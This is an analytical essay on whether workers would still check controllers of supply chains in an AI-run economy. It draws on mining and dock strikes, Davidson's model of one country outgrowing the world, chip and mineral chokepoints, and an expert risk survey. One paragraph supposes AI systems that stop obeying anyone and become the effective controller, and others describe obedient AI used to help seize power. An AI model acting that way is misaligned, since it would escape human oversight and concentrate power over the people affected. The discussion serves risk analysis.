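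## Scenarios of an AI-run economy, and whether workers would still be a check

People have often limited what a controller of supplies could do. In 1918, British miners who insisted on joining the army reduced the coal available to France and Italy. In 1973, managers at several oil companies knew where the cargoes were going during the embargo. A controller that ran its mines, ports and offices with AI systems would depend on far fewer people, so fewer could refuse or leak an order, or go on strike. This is the main reason to think automation could make control of supply chains more dangerous.

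### The argument that people would lose their leverage

80,000 Hours notes that large undertakings need many people. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, employed 130,000 at its peak. Anyone who runs something that large has to persuade the workforce that the aim is good, or at least acceptable. A small group with an AI workforce could skip this step. If machines did all the economic and military work, strikes and uprisings would have little force because people would have no valuable labour to withhold.

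80,000 Hours also argues that governments would have less reason to look after their citizens. Healthy, contented people work better and pay more tax, but that would matter much less to a government that got most of its revenue from AI companies. Automation could also make trade threats less politically risky. When a government cuts off exports to a large customer today, some of its exporters' workers lose their jobs, and they may protest or vote against it. If machines made the exports, fewer citizens would lose wages.

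MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, focus more on research. They estimate that AI's total cognitive labour is growing more than 500 times as fast as humans'. Once AI could replace human researchers, they expect a century of technological progress in less than a decade. One risk they list is a takeover by whoever controls the most capable AI. They compare the position of human institutions, which would not speed up to match, to living through the last century awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Workers might lose their jobs in the weeks a union needs to organise a strike ballot.

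Stead and Hobbs distinguish ordinary people from a leader's inner circle. Ordinary people have had some influence because rulers needed their labour, spending, military service and cooperation, and "human redundancy" would remove that influence. A leader has also needed generals, senior officials or board members, any of whom might organise a challenge. Loyal AI systems could replace them too. In a supply chain, neither the crane driver nor the port's director could then block an order.

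Nobody knows whether AI will replace workers this thoroughly. 80,000 Hours cites a survey in which leading AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could do all human tasks by 2047, but a 50% chance of all occupations being automated by 2116. The two questions are nearly the same, so the answers seem to depend heavily on the wording. In *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, Leicht thinks the evidence points as much to work being rearranged as to mass replacement. He adds that Americans, at least, still have a government that could tax or take over the AI companies.

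For the argument to hold, a controller only has to replace the people who could block a particular order, not every worker. The history of energy gives some idea of who those people might be.

### Coal miners, railwaymen and oil

The political theorist Timothy Mitchell argues in *Carbon Democracy* (2011) that workers' political power has depended partly on how energy moves. By the late nineteenth century, industrial countries relied on coal, which came from a few mining districts and travelled along a few railway lines. Miners worked underground in small groups, mostly out of their supervisors' sight. Together with railwaymen and dockers, they could cut off much of a country's energy by stopping work at a few points. Mitchell thinks this power helped workers win the vote, union rights and social insurance.

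Oil needed fewer workers than coal to produce the same amount of energy, and they worked above ground under closer supervision. Pumps and pipelines did much of the work that railwaymen had done. Tankers could also change course at sea, so a strike at one oilfield or port did less damage. Mitchell argues that American planners encouraged Western Europe to switch from coal to oil after the Second World War partly to weaken the coal unions. On his account, employers had already used oil's flexibility to get round strikes before it helped oil companies get round the Arab embargo.

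Oil workers, however, have sometimes had great power. In late 1978, strikes in Iran's oilfields and refineries stopped nearly all of the country's oil exports and helped bring down the shah. Coal, meanwhile, has coexisted with dictatorship. In *Carbon Technocracy* (2021), the historian Victor Seow studies the huge colliery at Fushun, in north-eastern China, which first Japanese and then Chinese governments ran without giving its miners much political power. Miners in many countries had a similar position in the energy system but won very different rights, so the position gave them at most an opportunity to win those rights.

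Strikers' leverage depends heavily on the other side's alternatives. British miners won large pay rises after strikes in 1972 and 1974, but lost the strike of 1984–85, after the government had built up coal stocks at power stations and arranged to burn more oil. Coal production needed the miners as much as before, but the country could last much longer without new coal.

Automation could serve the same purpose as those stocks. An AI system that ran a port at half the normal speed would be a poor replacement for dockworkers in an ordinary year, but it might let the port's operator outlast a strike.

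### The American dockworkers' strike of 2024

Dockworkers have used their leverage to slow automation. On 1 October 2024 about 45,000 members of the International Longshoremen's Association stopped work at ports from Maine to Texas, in their first coastwide strike since 1977. They returned after three days with an offer of a 62% pay rise over six years, up from about 50% just before the strike.

The two sides reached an agreement on automation in January 2025, a week before the union could have gone on strike again. Union members approved the contract in February, and it runs through September 2030. It keeps the ban on fully automated equipment, meaning machines that work without human involvement. Employers may introduce semi-automated equipment, but only with job protections. According to press reports, these include at least one additional worker for each new semi-automated crane.

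The strike is good evidence that workers who are still essential can bargain over the machines that might replace them. But it also depended on President Biden's decision not to use the Taft-Hartley Act, which lets a president ask a court to suspend a strike for 80 days. President George W. Bush had used the act in 2002 to reopen the West Coast ports after employers locked out their workers. A government that itself controlled the supply chains would have a strong reason to seek such an order.

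Workers who strike for pay also do not necessarily object to how their employer treats other people. Dockworkers would be a check on coercion only if they refused to help with it, as they occasionally have. In April 2008, dockworkers in Durban, South Africa, refused to unload a Chinese ship carrying arms for Zimbabwe, whose government was attacking its opponents after an election. A court also barred the arms from crossing South Africa, and the ship left without unloading them.

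### Who would still be essential

A controller would still need people to work at automated terminals and to keep the power supply and data centres running. The engineers who can change the software's priorities may matter most. If a controller wanted to move one country's cargo to the back of every queue, one engineer's refusal to make the change could be a bigger obstacle than a refusal by a thousand dockers.

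But a small group is easier to buy off. Suppose a terminal loses $10 million for each day it is closed. If it has 2,000 workers who each earn $100,000 a year, doubling their pay costs $200 million a year, as much as a 20-day stoppage. If it has only 40 essential technicians at the same salary, doubling their pay costs $4 million a year, less than half a day's losses. The technicians can demand a lot for themselves, but the controller can afford to pay them to keep working without objecting.

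A small group is also easier to replace in an emergency. In 1981 President Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 air traffic controllers who were striking illegally. Supervisors, military controllers and staff who had not joined the strike kept a reduced service running.

Removing workers could weaken host countries as well. Russia kept its seized aircraft flying because it had pilots and engineers who knew them. If a foreign operator automated a country's ports, the people who could run the cranes by hand would eventually retire or find other jobs. The country would lose staff who might refuse a harmful order and the people it would need to take the port back.

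Software could take over some of the workers' role as a check. 80,000 Hours suggests training AI systems to follow the law and checking them for secret loyalties to a person or group. A dispatch system that refused an illegal order to withhold fuel would constrain its controller only if the controller couldn't retrain it. Leaders who doubted their AI systems' obedience might also be less willing to rely on them to seize power. If the systems stopped obeying anyone, they could become the effective controller themselves, a risk 80,000 Hours ranks above power concentration.

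### Could one country outgrow the rest?

A country whose economy no longer depended on human workers might also grow much faster than it does now. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson examines whether the country leading in AI could end up producing nearly everything. He describes his conclusions as tentative and acknowledges that most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth much.

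If two economies both grow by 3% a year, the larger one keeps the same share of their combined output. Davidson expects this to change once AI and robots can do both mental and physical work. An economy could then use its output to build more workers, which would produce more output and build still more workers. Growth would accelerate as the economy became larger. He illustrates this with the equation

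*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*).

Here *Y*₀ is an economy's starting output, *t* is the number of years, and *k* is a constant that, multiplied by current output, gives the growth rate at any moment. Suppose a leading country starts with 60 units of output, the rest of the world starts with 40, and *k* is 0.001. The leader initially grows by 6% a year and the rest of the world by 4%.

| Year | Leader's output | Rest of the world's output | Leader's share |
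|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 5 | 86 | 50 | 63% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16 | 1,500 | 111 | 93% |

By year 15, the leader is growing 60% a year and the others 10%. Most of the change in shares comes late, so other countries might see little cause for alarm in the first decade. The equation must break down eventually, because it gives the leader infinite output after 16 years and 8 months. Davidson's argument only requires growth to become very fast for a while, with output doubling every couple of years. He thinks output could double in weeks at the limits of technology.

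Trade can reverse the result. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and if the countries that produce the rest trade freely with one another, they can grow like one large economy. With the same *k*, a country that starts with 25 units and faces a bloc with 75 falls to less than 5% of the total after 12 years. Davidson accepts this and concludes that the leader needs more than half of world output at the start.

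Davidson thinks AI could get the United States there, since Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the industrial revolution. The American share can't grow eightfold from 25%, but if American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, the ratio would rise from 1:3 to 8:3. That is a share of 73%, close to Davidson's figure of about 70%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output, so they could also do it as a bloc.

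But no country makes everything it needs. If the United States stopped trading, it would have to rediscover how to make ASML's lithography machines, among many other things. Davidson replies that a break in trade would hurt every country, so even if output everywhere fell to a third of its previous level, the leader would keep its share of the total and could still outgrow the others. The leader might also cut ties gradually, or use the threat of a break to negotiate trade terms that preserved its lead.

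His reply works best if growth is already extremely fast. In the equation, a smaller economy also grows more slowly, so if both sides fell to a third of their output, the leader would need 45 years instead of 15 to reach 86%. Davidson expects a much quicker recovery because output might be doubling every year or even every week. The losses might also be unequal. If the leader's output fell from 60 to 20 and the rest of the world's only from 40 to 27, the leader would no longer have the larger economy.

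Davidson finds the objection that followers can copy the leader more convincing. The leader has to invent new technologies, while followers can buy a robot and take it apart, train their AI on the answers of the leader's models, or steal the designs. Even a small advantage from copying could cancel the leader's faster growth. If copying raised the followers' *k* from 0.001 to 0.0015 in the example, both sides would grow at the same rate and the shares would stay at 60% and 40%.

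To keep technology from spreading abroad, a government would have to stop its own companies from making profitable sales. For example, American AI companies would earn a lot by telling German workers how to build better robots in German factories. The robots would then be in Germany, and competition between the American companies could leave most of the gains with the Germans. Davidson therefore expects technology to spread unless the leading country makes a large, well-coordinated effort to contain it.

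He suggests two groups that might make this effort. An alliance led by the United States could extend its export controls on AI chips to keep authoritarian countries behind. Or a small group could seize power and use obedient AI systems to run the government and much of the economy. The replacement of workers matters most to his argument in the second case, because exporters and officials with their own interests would no longer get in the way.

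A member of an alliance would have another reason to hesitate. If 51 of 100 equally rich people can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of those 51 can later outgrow the remaining 25. Davidson replies that a shared ideology could hold an alliance together, and that a single country's government could stop part of its economy from breaking away.

He considers it unlikely that one company could outgrow the world, although a company would find it easier than a country to coordinate its sales. If a company had a monopoly on the best AI for nine months and started with $1 trillion of machines and buildings, that stock would have to double every month to reach $512 trillion and overtake the rest of the world, which has about $400 trillion. Davidson had estimated a doubling time of about one year soon after AI could replace human workers. At that rate, overtaking the rest of the world would take almost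 nine years. He later added that faster doubling now seemed more plausible to him.

### What the leader would still need from others

A leader in AI would itself depend on foreign suppliers. *Artificial Intelligence*, the paper on chokepoints in the AI supply chain, compares the chain's stages using the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the version of Hirschman's measure that competition authorities use. The index is the sum of the squares of each supplier's percentage share, so four equal suppliers score 2,500 and a single supplier scores 10,000. American authorities consider a market highly concentrated if its score is above 1,800.

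| Stage | Largest share | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Use of advanced AI models | 19%, one company | About 1,150 |
| Cloud computing | 63%, three companies | 1,410 |
| High-bandwidth memory | About 57%, one company | 4,174 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 90%, TSMC of Taiwan | 8,100 |
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | 100%, ASML of the Netherlands | 10,000 |
| Rare-earth processing | 90%, China | 8,100 |
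| Gallium production | 99%, China | 9,804 |

The supply of AI models is much less concentrated than the supply of things needed to build and run them. An American company with the world's best model could be unable to expand if Taiwan, the Netherlands or China withheld supplies. A cut-off would not immediately stop the company's AI, because chips already in its data centres would keep working, but it would slow the growth that outgrowing the world depends on. In the earlier example, halving the leader's *k* would leave it with 52% of world output after 15 years instead of 86%.

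These scores measure different kinds of control. The chip scores count companies, while the mineral scores count countries and treat all of China's producers as one supplier. Grouping them is reasonable when Beijing licenses exports, but less so otherwise. The AI model score comes from a single service that connects users to many models, so it may not represent the whole market.

A high score can also change. *Artificial Intelligence* finds that, for every mineral with reported reserves, the reserves are less geographically concentrated than the mining. Where it has refining figures, mining is less concentrated than refining. Gallium comes mostly from processing alumina, the raw material for aluminium. Western plants refine about a third of the world's alumina but recover almost none of the gallium in it. One estimate in the paper is that existing bauxite and zinc processing could supply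 five times as much gallium as is now produced. Adding recovery equipment to existing plants is much easier than building a rival to ASML.

Some limits on growth are domestic. A new American power plant typically waits about five years to connect to the grid, and plants with a combined capacity of roughly 2,600 gigawatts are in the queue. An AI-run economy might build faster or generate power off the grid. If it could not, a shortage of electricity would limit growth long before output began doubling every few weeks.

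### Why being larger is different from having leverage

A country could produce 86% of the world's output and still have little economic leverage over the rest. In the example above, the other countries' output also rises, from 40 to 100. If they make their own food, fuel and machines, the leader cannot win concessions by threatening to cut off supplies, though it might still be able to overpower them militarily.

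A leader's goals of growth and leverage can conflict. If it wants to outgrow others, it has a reason to keep its best machines at home, where foreigners can't copy them, but to gain leverage it has to sell those machines abroad until customers depend on them. It could try to do both by renting out access to AI while keeping the models on its own computers, although customers might still use the answers to train competing models.

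Size does make a cut-off easier to bear. Suppose that ending trade would reduce each side's output by 10 units. With outputs of 60 and 40, the leader would lose 17% and the others 25%. With outputs of 600 and 100, the leader would lose less than 2% and the others 10%. Large economies had a similar advantage in the trade simulations. Outgrowing the others would therefore make the leader's threats much stronger, if trade continued and the leader still had goods that the others could not replace.

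### Countries without frontier AI

Access to the most advanced, or "frontier", AI could become a source of leverage. Leicht argues that 193 countries have no company at the frontier and risk ending up on a "permanent periphery". They might stay comfortable by today's standards, but they would have less and less to offer the leading countries. Leicht assumes that AI will keep improving quickly and transform the economy.

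Most customers who could pay used to be able to buy frontier AI. In April 2026, Anthropic limited its Mythos model to selected organisations, all initially in the United States. When the company wanted to expand access, the American government objected, citing security and a shortage of computing power. Leicht reports that the government later used its export-control powers in a dispute with Anthropic, in effect cutting off global access to another leading model, Claude Fable 5.

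These events show that the United States can deny or allocate access to AI models. They are weaker evidence that it can win concessions from other countries by doing so, because the Fable dispute was between the US government and an American company, and foreign users were bystanders.

Foreign users also have alternatives. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, Chinese models that anyone can download accounted for about 66% of activity on the service it studied in July 2026. A hospital or factory may not need the best model. Leicht replies that having the best model matters more in direct contests, such as cyberattacks or financial trading, where a model that is good enough now may soon lose to a better one. He also expects developers behind the leaders to struggle to afford enough chips, and says Chinese companies seem to be moving away from releasing their models for free.

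Governments may try to protect themselves by requiring public bodies to buy domestic AI. Leicht thinks this would make many countries more dependent in the end. Firms stuck with worse AI would become less competitive and need protection too, until much of the economy was protected. He would prefer these countries to secure access to frontier AI and specialise in things that its makers need. The Netherlands and Taiwan already specialise in this way in chipmaking, so they have something to withhold in return, unlike a country that buys AI and sells only easily replaced goods.

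### How experts rank the risk

A large survey suggests that many AI specialists take concentrated power seriously. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

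For each risk they knew about, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. They did this twice, first assuming that governments and companies continued as usual, then assuming that both took practical, cost-effective precautions.

Power centralisation ranked fourth by average severity, at 3.47 out of 5, but the three risks above it all scored 3.49, so the exact ranking means little. On average, experts gave power centralisation an 18% chance of causing catastrophic harm if governments and companies continued as usual (confidence interval 12% to 25%). With precautions, this fell to 11%. When everyone could name three main concerns from the full list, 23.5% chose power centralisation, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%.

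An event counted as "catastrophic" if it caused more than a million deaths, financial losses above $100 billion, or comparable damage to things such as democracy. A loss of $100 billion is about a thousandth of the world's annual output, so an event could meet that threshold without giving anyone lasting control over other countries. The definition of power centralisation was also broad and included an unfair distribution of AI's benefits. Saeri and colleagues did not ask separately about leverage from supply chains.

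The experts knew about AI risks but did not necessarily have a record of accurate forecasts. People who worry about these risks may also have been more likely to take part. Saeri and colleagues note that experts disagreed most about the chance of extreme harm, especially for risks such as power centralisation that have no clear historical frequency. The survey is good evidence that specialists consider concentrated power a serious concern, but its 18% is not an estimate of the chance that someone will gain control of global supply chains.
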